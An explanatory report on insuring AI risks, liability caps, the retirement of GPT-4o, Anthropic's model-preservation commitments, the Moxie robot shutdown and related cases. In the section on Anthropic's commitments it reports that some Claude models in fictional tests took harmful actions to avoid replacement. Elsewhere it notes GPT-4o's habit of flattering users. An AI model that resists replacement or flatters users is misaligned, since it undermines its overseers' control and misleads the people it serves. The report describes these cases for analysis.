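*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, as saying that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. This leaves companies that use AI exposed, because providers accept little liability towards them. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that pays OpenAI $50,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a model's mistake could generally recover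 at most 1% of the loss from OpenAI.

### Why AI is hard to price

To set a price, an insurer estimates how often customers will claim and how much the average claim will cost. If 20 out of 10,000 similar warehouses burn down each year, at an average cost of $500,000, the expected loss is

20 × $500,000 / 10,000 = $1,000 per warehouse

The insurer adds its expenses and a return for the investors whose money it holds in reserve for bad years.

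Insurers lack reliable figures for how often AI will lead to a claim and how large the average claim will be. Suppose an insurer has 300 AI customers and no claims in its first year. By the rule of three, the yearly chance of a claim could still be as high as 1% per customer. If the average claim is $1 million, the expected yearly loss is anywhere between zero and $10,000 per customer. The average is also a guess. CSIS lists losses from false AI output that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to a $110 million defamation claim against Google.

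Waiting for more data helps insurers less with AI than with warehouses. Claims from 2025 mostly concern models that providers have since changed or retired, and a customer may switch models in the middle of a one-year policy. Many insurers don't know which models their customers use. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, most answers were based on opinion rather than data.

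Insurers that know little about the risks of AI systems also face adverse selection, because the businesses with the riskiest systems have the most reason to buy insurance. They face moral hazard too, because a business may take less care once it is insured. An insurer that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones has to charge both the same, and the careful ones may then decide that the policy is too expensive.

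### A thousand customers and one model

Suppose an insurer knows that each of its 1,000 customers has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million that year.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of making a $1 million claim because an AI system fails. If the failures are independent, the number of claims will usually be close to ten, with a standard deviation of about three. With $20 million in reserve, the insurer could pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years. But if all the customers rely on one model and fail together, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of claims worth $1 billion. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs 50 times as much in reserve.

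That money has a cost. Suppose, ignoring expenses, that investors want 8% a year on whatever the premiums do not cover. In millions of dollars, the total premium P for a required fund F is

P = 10 + 0.08 × (F − P)

| How the customers fail | Fund needed | Premium per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $20 million | $10,700 |
| In ten groups of 100, each using a different model | $100 million | $16,700 |
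| All together | $1 billion | $83,300 |

Few businesses would pay $83,300 for a policy with an expected payout of $10,000. An insurer could address this by limiting how many customers depend on any one model, as in the second row. With ten models that fail independently, a fund of $100 million is enough in more than 99.5% of years. However, the insurer would have to know about every model inside its customers' software. Models from different providers can also share a weakness, such as sycophancy.

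Insurers can learn little from past claims about the risk of a shared failure. An insurer whose customers all used the same model would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without a claim, and might conclude that it was charging too much.

Real cases will fall between these extremes, since a faulty update rarely harms every business that uses it. But a power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote operators for the same reason. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford one provider's mistake turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

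### Specialist AI policies

Several insurers now sell cover that names AI explicitly. CSIS describes these products:

| Product | What triggers a payment | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | The system misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | Insurer and customer agree on the measure for a particular use |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output or breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
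| Testudo | A legal claim over generative AI during the policy period | For medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI |
| AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights or breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

AIUC insures each customer for up to $50 million. It requires customers to certify their AI agents against its own standard, and outside evaluators test those agents every quarter. One of its policyholders is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

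A performance trigger like Munich Re's avoids arguments about who was careless. Suppose a bank uses a tool to check loan documents and insures it against an error rate above 2%. If the tool gets 3.5% of 100,000 documents wrong and each error costs $40, the policy could pay for the 1,500 extra errors, or $60,000. This kind of policy works well for drift, but it doesn't cover failures that nobody thought to measure.

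Little is publicly known about what specialist policies have paid. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey say ordinary policies are already paying some AI claims. They consider fears that AI is uninsurable exaggerated or unwarranted, and expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. The cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Rosanes points out that when ISO excluded cyber losses, businesses could already buy separate cyber policies, whereas no state-regulated standard product yet replaces the excluded AI cover.

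### Whether insurers make technology safer

An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to demand precautions. It can offer lower prices to careful customers, inspect their systems and compare accidents across hundreds of companies. Kalinich told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that insurance encourages businesses to change their behaviour and imposes performance standards.

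Fire insurance is the best historical evidence that insurers can shape safety standards. Insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and cities still base their safety codes on its model rules. US car insurers funded a crash-testing institute whose ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers put considerable effort into pricing each reactor site's risk accurately.

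Cyber insurance is the main evidence against the idea that insurers will make AI safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on security. Their security requirements were shallow, and they often reimbursed customers for ransom payments, which may have helped to finance further attacks.

Insuring AI is probably more like insuring against cyber risks than against fire. An inspector can see whether a building has sprinklers, but an insurer learns little about how a customer's AI agents behave from answers to a questionnaire. Insurers could learn more from regular outside tests, as long as customers do not move to an insurer that requires fewer. CSIS recommends that licensed organisations verify AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored its paper. That sponsorship is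 a reason for caution about the recommendation, although insurers do have trouble verifying how AI systems behave.

Even a diligent insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay. Under a policy with a $50 million limit, a $5 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $50 million accident, so it has no financial reason to ask for precautions that prevent only the disaster.

### Losses larger than a company can pay

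AI companies' disclosures suggest that this gap is already large. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to reports from October 2025, though Semafor notes that sources disputed the figure. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement, partly from its own funds. In its October 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

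Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive sets money aside for losses, but the parent's shareholders still bear them.

A company that cannot pay for the worst outcome has too little incentive to prevent it. Suppose a provider worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the provider's owners can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is $100 million a year. A precaution that removes the danger for $300 million a year is worth taking under the Hand formula, because it costs less than the expected harm, but it costs the owners more than they expect to lose without it.

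### Compulsory insurance

One response is to make AI companies buy insurance, as almost every American state requires of drivers. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for this, using nuclear power as the model. Mandatory insurance would guarantee victims some money and give the insurer a reason to examine the company's safety measures.

The main objection is that a government cannot require cover that nobody sells. A $10 billion requirement might in effect ban the most powerful models, which some supporters would accept. Insurers could probably provide $300 million, but that would do little about the disasters that motivate the proposal. The law would also have to stop companies from meeting the requirement through a captive, an insurer they own themselves, because then no outsider would be checking their risks.

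### Government backstops

A government can instead promise to pay the part of a loss that is too large for private insurers. Utilities were reluctant to build American nuclear plants without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, the industry shares the next layer of losses, and the federal government backs both. In Europe, the Paris Convention combines at least €700 million of private cover with €500 million from the national government and €300 million from a group of states, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

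The AIUC report outlines a version for AI in which private insurance would pay about $500 million, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund held $20 billion, the government would have to cover $79.5 billion of a $100 billion disaster.

The main objection to a government promise to cover the worst losses is that taxpayers would subsidise the most dangerous part of the business, and providers might take more risks as a result. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the US law also caps the nuclear industry's liability, so the companies never face the full cost of the worst accident. The government could charge for its promise, but it would then have to estimate the same unknown odds that deter insurers.

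Deciding when the backstop applies would also be harder for AI than for nuclear power. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, while one faulty model could cause small losses at thousands of businesses over several months. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug maker Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion.

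### Punitive damages for near catastrophes

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If an AI system caused a modest harm that could have been a catastrophe too large to insure or compensate, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The company would pay for that risk while it still had money.

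In the example of the $100 billion provider, the damage beyond what the company could pay is $900 billion, with an expected cost of $900 million a year. If about 30 smaller cases a year came to court from the same danger, each would carry

$900 million / 30 = $30 million

in punitive damages. Together with the $100 million that the owners already stood to lose, the company would face the full expected harm of $1 billion. The $300 million precaution would then be worth buying, provided it also prevented the smaller cases.

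The main objection is that courts would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Honest experts could easily disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and at the lower probability the award in each case should be $300,000. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger in place.

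Existing law is another obstacle to Weil's proposal, which would apply even to a company that had taken reasonable care. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a point Tesla relies on in the Autopilot case. Most states would therefore probably have to change their law first.

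## The retirement of GPT-4o

A provider can prevent further harm from a flawed model by retiring it, or withdrawing it according to a plan, but by then people and software may depend on it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back within days after protests, and withdrew it for good in February 2026. Other companies' software can still use some versions until 14 January 2027 through OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to a model.

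### Two withdrawals from ChatGPT

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. According to Willison (2025) in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, OpenAI gave no notice period, and old conversations reopened in the closest version of GPT-5.

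Users protested on Reddit and on X, where they used the hashtag #keep4o. The next day OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman wrote that if OpenAI ever retired it, "we will give plenty of notice". In September the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Some users who had regained GPT-4o could therefore still lose it in the conversations they cared about most.

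On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users only 15 days' notice. The company said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had asked for, that just 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people used. Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people.

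The 0.1% figure understates demand, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. OpenAI gave longer notice when it later retired GPT-4.5 (30 days) and o3 (90 days) from ChatGPT, according to its *Model release notes*.

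### The versions for developers

OpenAI's API offered dated versions of GPT-4o, which stayed the same, and chatgpt-4o-latest, which changed whenever OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026 after 91 days' notice. The newest dated version is from November 2024, and Wu found that OpenAI never issued one matching the later model in ChatGPT. The version that people had campaigned to keep therefore disappeared from the API four days after it left ChatGPT.

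On 14 October 2026, OpenAI told developers that the dated versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, which is 92 days' notice. Its policy, published before October, is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It has cited no such concern on its list of retirements. A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum about a shutdown "without required notice" seems justified.

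### Why providers retire models

Even when few people use an old model, its provider keeps it loaded on expensive chips so that it can answer quickly. Suppose one copy of a model occupies eight chips and can handle 200 conversations at once, and the provider always runs two copies in case one fails. An old model with 20 conversations then needs the same 16 chips as a popular model with 400, so each conversation costs 20 times as much. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number.

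This explains the retirement of rarely used models better than that of GPT-4o. GPT-4o had 100,000 paying users a day, so OpenAI could probably have kept the model's chips reasonably busy, though it may have wanted them for newer models.

Each model also needs its own safety tests, filters and documentation, and has to work with new features. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 email to developers, OpenAI gave reliability and simpler model selection as its reasons for retiring another group of models.

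Keeping an old model in service can also be dangerous, because its weaknesses remain while attackers learn more about them. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also had a history of flattering users, and families have sued over its conversations. A company that kept selling the model without addressing these problems would find its decision hard to defend in court.

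VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports another argument, that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This is weak evidence, since users of any popular product may object when it disappears, whether or not it was harming them.

A sudden removal has its own risks. Willison, discussing a point made by the professor Casey Fiesler, notes that people who rely on a model for advice about their lives could find its loss sudden and unpleasant. The removal in August 2025 was probably riskier for someone in a crisis than the one in February, which had a date announced in advance.

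### Attachment and the loss of a working tool

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and classified every post. About 27% expressed attachment, for instance by mourning GPT-4o as a friend. About 13% said they depended on it as a tool, including one from a creative professional who called its removal without notice a huge blow to business.

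Of the 501 posts about attachment or a lost tool, 309 were only about attachment, 99 were only about a lost tool, and 93 were about both. Nearly half of the posts about a lost tool therefore also expressed attachment.

Lai found that the way OpenAI made the change also mattered. Among posts that used words such as "forced", 52% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. But only 31 posts used such words, so the finding is tentative.

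Wu collected far more material, 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and had a language model classify them. In the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the reasons included:

| Reason | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style or quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
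| Personalised help or a shared history of working together | 11% |

A post could have two reasons. Attachment again appears more often than practical help, but the categories do not separate them cleanly, because a novelist who misses GPT-4o's style may be missing a tool. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI will also shut down, on 14 January 2027. Other researchers will then be unable to repeat the work with the same model.

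Neither study shows what a typical user thought. People who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to post under #keep4o, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. The mixed feelings were not confined to English speakers, since *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found comments about attachment in both Japanese and English. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) points out that no earlier published study had tested claims that the newer models were colder.

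The two losses need different remedies. Someone who has lost a tool needs a stable version and time to test a replacement, but a more capable replacement may not comfort someone who was attached to the old model. For attached users, Lai suggests archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to the new model. OpenAI's settings for warmth and enthusiasm partly provide that continuity, but a provider that recreates the attachment may also recreate the dependency it wanted to reduce.

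### When the new model passes more tests

A deployer that has built software on one model has to check it again on the successor. Suppose a hospital uses GPT-4o to sort patients' messages by urgency and has 1,000 test messages. The old model sorts 900 correctly and the new one 920, yet 40 messages that the old model got right now go wrong:

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
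| Old model passes | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model fails | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new model fixes 60 cases and breaks 40. If the hospital receives 10,000 messages a day and the tests are representative, the new model will missort 400 messages a day that the old model would have sorted correctly. Staff may know the old model's weak points and double-check those messages, but they have learned to trust it on the messages that the new model gets wrong.

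The hospital therefore needs to read all 40 cases. If they are routine requests sent to the wrong desk, it can probably accept the new model. If two of them are chest pains that the model marked as not urgent, it should not accept the model, even though the total has improved.

The improvement is also uncertain. Only the 100 messages on which the models differ help show which is better, and if the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 6% of the time. Some of the 40 failures may also be due to randomness in a model's answers. If the hospital reruns the 900 messages that the old model handled successfully and the old model fails on 15 of them, a similar number of the new failures may have little to do with the change of model. The hospital can run this check only while the old model is available.

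A provider cannot do this testing for its customers. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said it is impossible to prevent a new model from doing worse on some uses, especially where developers had tuned their instructions to the old model's quirks (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### A migration plan

The hospital could organise the change in six steps:

| Step | What the hospital does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
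| Inventory | Lists every program that uses the old model | It overlooks an old website plugin |
| Fixed versions | Names a dated version in its software | A name like "latest" starts pointing to a different model |
| Retesting | Runs the same cases on both models and reads each new failure | A better average hides a dangerous mistake |
| Parallel running | Sends live messages to both models but uses only the old one's answers | The old model shuts down before rare cases appear |
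| Cut-over | Moves 1% of messages to the new model, then 10%, then all | It switches everything in the last week |
| Way back | Keeps the old version ready in case of trouble | The provider has already shut it down |

For the inventory, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains how customers can export a record of the models they have used. That record does not show models inside other suppliers' software, so Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) recommends searching plugins and integrations as well as the organisation's own code.

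OpenAI advises developers to compare cost and response time as well as answers when they retest. It suggests replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Instructions written for GPT-4o may therefore need changes.

Deployers that fine-tuned GPT-4o have a harder task. Their versions will shut down with the original, and according to Digital Matters, OpenAI's self-service system will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on 15 December 2026. They may therefore have to reproduce the same behaviour with written instructions or move to another provider.

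A realistic schedule might allow two weeks for the inventory, four for retesting, four for parallel running and two for the cut-over, or 84 days. GPT-4o's 92 days of notice would then leave eight days for the hospital to return to the old model if it needed to. Six months' notice would leave about 100 days. With 60 days' notice, the old model would shut down during the parallel running. After the shutdown, the hospital's fallback has to be another model it has already tested, or staff who can sort the messages by hand.

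### How much notice providers give

The terms below come from the providers' own pages. The Microsoft and Google Cloud terms date from spring 2026, and the rest from late 2026. Amazon's terms come from AWS's *Model lifecycle* and apply to Bedrock, its service for using models from many companies.

| Provider | Minimum notice for generally available models | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months, or three for specialised versions | Shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
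| Anthropic | 60 days | Lists an earliest possible retirement date for each active model |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days | No planned retirement within a year of launch |
| Amazon Bedrock | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model | Customers may lose access after 15 days without use during the notice period |
| Google Cloud | No fixed number of days | Sets a retirement date once the next stable version is out |

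The notice customers get can differ from the published minimum. OpenAI gave less than its minimum for GPT-4o. Anthropic gave more than six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but has given only 60 to 62 days for every retirement date it has set in 2026. Notice periods are still longer than in March 2023, when OpenAI gave developers three days' warning that it would shut down its Codex models, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

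Customers who use a model through another company may get even less time. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its Copilot programming assistant 25 days' notice, although OpenAI's API will offer GPT-4.1 for seven months after Copilot drops it. A careful deployer that keeps the old model only for emergencies might find that its access has lapsed under Amazon's inactivity rule when it needs the model.

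Sixty days is probably enough for a chatbot that recommends films, but it is too short for many regulated uses. Suppose the hospital wants to show that the new model makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 messages. By the rule of three, it needs 3,000 messages without such a mistake. A clinician who spends five minutes on each needs 250 hours, or just over six weeks of full-time work. If a dangerous mistake turns up near the end and the hospital changes its instructions to the model, the check has to start again. Two rounds take about 88 days, nearly all the notice OpenAI gave for GPT-4o.

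This leaves out any approval the hospital or its supplier needs. If the software counts as a medical device and its change control plan does not cover a new model, the FDA may have to approve the switch, and even six months could be tight.

A regulated deployer should therefore negotiate a longer period before it builds anything. OpenAI can sometimes provide dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Amazon allows private agreements between a customer and a model's provider. A deployer can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no provider can switch it off. But once the provider stops supporting that model, it becomes an orphaned system and the deployer must deal with newly discovered weaknesses alone. Since OpenAI reserves the right to act faster for safety reasons, every deployer also needs a fallback for a shutdown with little or no notice.

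### Anthropic's commitments to retired models

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement, record any preferences the model has about future models, and keep the transcript with a report on the model's use. It did not promise to act on those preferences.

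Anthropic gave four reasons:

- In fictional tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse.
- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers can learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

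The safety reason depends on models behaving better if retirement is less final. This is possible, but future models would have to learn about the promise and believe it. Anthropic's announcement includes no test of whether they do. The research reason is easier to accept. Preserved weights could also serve as evidence after an accident.

Storing a model's weights is cheap. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, which would cost about $480 a year at a cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Protecting the files from theft probably costs more.

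In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who valued particular models. Anthropic introduced a standard process and published a support page.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still choose the model in the Claude app and developers can apply for API access. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter, which staff review but do not edit, after it expressed an interest in sharing its "musings". Anthropic has not promised the same for other models. It acknowledges that a model's answers in interviews can depend on the context and on its trust in the company, so they are uncertain evidence of what the model prefers, if it has preferences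 at all.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's original promises as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but said much more remained to be done, especially to preserve access. Storing a model's weights does not by itself let customers use the model. In the discussion of the article, one reader questioned the argument about cost, noting that OpenAI had around 100 models in its API. Another suggested restarting old models from time to time, which might need little computing power because most of the cost comes from serving millions of users.

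Occasional access of this kind would suit researchers and investigators, who can wait for a scheduled session, but not a hospital that has to sort messages every day. For such customers, Anthropic's 60 days' notice matters more than its promise to keep the weights. That promise would end if Anthropic went out of business.

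## Moxie, a robot whose maker closed

Moxie is a blue robot about a foot tall, made for children aged 5 to 10. It tells jokes and stories, plays games and talks with children about their feelings. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing and that every Moxie would probably stop working within days. Moxie's owners were losing the company as well as the product, whereas people who missed GPT-4o could still complain to OpenAI and switch to a newer model.

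### A robot that could not work alone

According to The Robot Report, Moxie launched in 2020 at $1,499, including a year's subscription that normally cost $59.99 a month. By the time of the closure, the robot sold for $799. Embodied told buyers in its *Moxie Subscription Plan* that natural conversation and personalised content needed cloud services with continuing costs. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* notes that every question a child asks such a robot costs the company money. Embodied therefore had to keep paying for as long as children used their robots, even if it sold no more of them.

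Embodied blamed its closure on a lead investor who withdrew from a funding round at the last minute. It told parents in its *Closing FAQs* that the robot would not work offline and that nobody could reproduce the cloud services at home. Customer support, repairs, warranties and the parent app would end. Embodied would not give refunds, but it would try to prioritise purchases from the previous 30 days if someone bought the company. Parents still paying in instalments had to contact their lender. The terms of service allowed Embodied to stop at any time without notice, and it described its few days' warning as a courtesy.

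Embodied also supplied a letter to help parents explain the shutdown to their children, some of whom were attached to the robot. One parent wrote, "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed" (Sara Harrison, MIT Technology Review, extracted in Longreads, 2026). In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) studied the company's announcements and owners' reactions online. They concluded that Embodied had left parents to deal with the emotional and technical consequences, and that makers of social robots plan a child's first meeting with the robot far more carefully than the last.

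People disagree about who was responsible. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of distressed children and asked whom they held responsible. Respondents named the company most often, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. They were almost evenly split on whether the service should have to continue. The researchers had chosen clips that showed the children's distress, which may have led respondents to assign more blame, so the survey is better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one is.

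### What owners got back

Later in December, Embodied announced a plan to save the robots, as AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last-minute open-sourcing effort* reports. The result was OpenMoxie, free software that lets a home computer take the place of Embodied's servers. In *OpenMoxie Release*, a letter to owners, Embodied said it would switch off its servers by 30 January. Each robot first had to install an update, and owners had to manage without technical support.

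According to DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's web page, the software restores the robot's daily missions, reading and a workout game, but not the parent app or several newer activities. Parents can remove activities their child dislikes and write simple conversations of their own. They need a computer that stays on, some confidence with technical instructions, and a paid OpenAI account for speech recognition and chat. OpenMoxie is therefore only partly local and still depends on OpenAI, which also retires models.

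Yang and colleagues call OpenMoxie damage control rather than genuine consumer protection. That fairly describes what most families could do with it, but it is a little hard on a team that wrote the software while the company was dissolving. OpenMoxie would have been more useful if Embodied had built it earlier, when it still had staff to help owners install it.

Moxie Robots, which Kush Taneja founded in 2025 according to its *About Us*, later acquired the rights. It charges $39 a month or $348 a year, so a family that had already paid $799 would pay another $1,044 over three years at the annual rate. The company can revive any robot with software from September 2022 or later, even if the owner missed Embodied's final update. It estimates that about 5% of robots have older software. Owners of those robots can open them and install new software by hand, or buy another robot for $499.

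The new company, Moxie Robots, did not receive Embodied's data. This protected the children's privacy but means a revived Moxie does not remember the child. Embodied could have reduced this loss by letting parents download the robot's memories before the shutdown. Moxie Robots also accepts no liability for anything Embodied agreed to.

### What makes a system orphaned

A Moxie running on OpenMoxie is an orphaned system, because families still use it but its provider no longer supports it. Embodied promised no patches and left further work to volunteers, so the robot has no regular source of repairs. A parent who installs OpenMoxie also becomes responsible for securing a device with a microphone in a child's room.

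It also has no central monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, and that 20,000 robots each have ten conversations a week. A company that checked all of them would find about 20 cases a week. A single family would encounter a case about once every 19 years, and could not tell that it was part of a pattern.

If a parent notices something dangerous, nobody is responsible for receiving the report and warning other owners. The parent can complain to OpenAI about the model's answer or post on Reddit, where Embodied directed owners who had questions, but neither OpenAI nor Reddit can recall the robots.

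Owners of a discontinued robot may have no one to sue who can pay them. If 20,000 Moxie owners had each claimed $799 from Embodied, the claims would have totalled about $16 million, but the company was closing because it had run out of money. When a company is insolvent, secured lenders are usually paid before customers. The European Union's new liability for missing updates would not help owners much if the company no longer existed, unless an insurer, importer or other solvent business was also liable.

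### How to keep a product working

A provider can prepare for its own failure in several ways:

| Measure | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow: an outside agent holds the code and releases it if the provider fails | The agent's fee, and staff time to deposit every new version | The deposit may be out of date, or customers may be unable to run it |
| Local operation: the product works without the provider's servers | Extra engineering, and perhaps a faster chip in every device | A small local model may be less capable, and nobody repairs its flaws |
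| Reserve: the provider sets money aside to run the servers for a while | Several months of server bills | The money runs out, and creditors may claim it first |
| Handover: another company takes over | Little in advance, apart from keeping rights and records in order | There may be no buyer, or the buyer may raise the price |

Escrow suits a hospital or bank better than a family, because hospitals and banks have technical staff who can run the code. Besides the code, the deposit has to include passwords, configuration files and the keys that let devices accept updates. If the product relies on another company's model, as OpenMoxie does, the escrow agent cannot hold that model.

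A reserve can be surprisingly cheap. Suppose the servers cost $5 a month for each of 20,000 robots. Six months would then cost

$5 × 6 × 20,000 = $600,000

or $30 per robot, less than 4% of the $799 price. This leaves out wages for the few engineers who would keep the service running. The provider would have to put the money in a trust that creditors cannot reach, and do so while it was still healthy. A young company short of cash has every reason to put this off, so reserves will probably remain rare unless customers or the law demand them.

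A handover to another company costs the least to prepare for but is the hardest to rely on. When the vacuum cleaner company iRobot went bankrupt, its Chinese manufacturer acquired it, according to Semafor's *iRobot founder faces Chinese market again*. But Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* reports that when Aldebaran, which made the NAO and Pepper robots used in classrooms, collapsed in 2025, its customers did not know what support they would get.

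A tested local mode and a six-month reserve would probably have been the best combination for Moxie. The reserve would have given families time to install the local version and given Embodied time to look for a buyer before the robots stopped working.

### Knight Capital's unused code

Moxie's owners wanted to keep a system that was about to stop. The opposite problem occurs when a system can still run after everyone believes it has stopped. The best-known example involved conventional trading software, rather than AI, at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the case in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

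Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would not stop when an order was complete.

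In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked.

On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server activated the old code. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight lost about $460 million.

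In one of its first attempts to fix the problem, the company removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse, because those servers then started running Power Peg too. Staff have to know what an earlier version contains before they restore it.

The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Deleting the old code in 2003 would have removed the danger. A company could make the same kind of mistake with AI if, for example, it replaced a model but left the old one connected to a forgotten program.

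### AI debris

Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that a withdrawn AI system can cause trouble even when none of its code remains. Frimpong uses "AI debris" for whatever a system leaves behind in an institution that continues to influence the institution's decisions, reputation or abilities, and lists six kinds: lost trust, responsibility that nobody accepts, lost skills, contaminated records, leftover procedures and harm that nobody has put right.

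These can persist in several ways. A model's fraud labels may stay in customer files, where staff or a later model treat them as facts. Someone the system wrongly refused a benefit may still be in debt. Staff may keep following a checklist based on the model's scores, or may have forgotten how to judge cases without it. Frimpong gives auditors a question for each kind, such as whether current records still contain the system's classifications and whether staff could do the work competently today.

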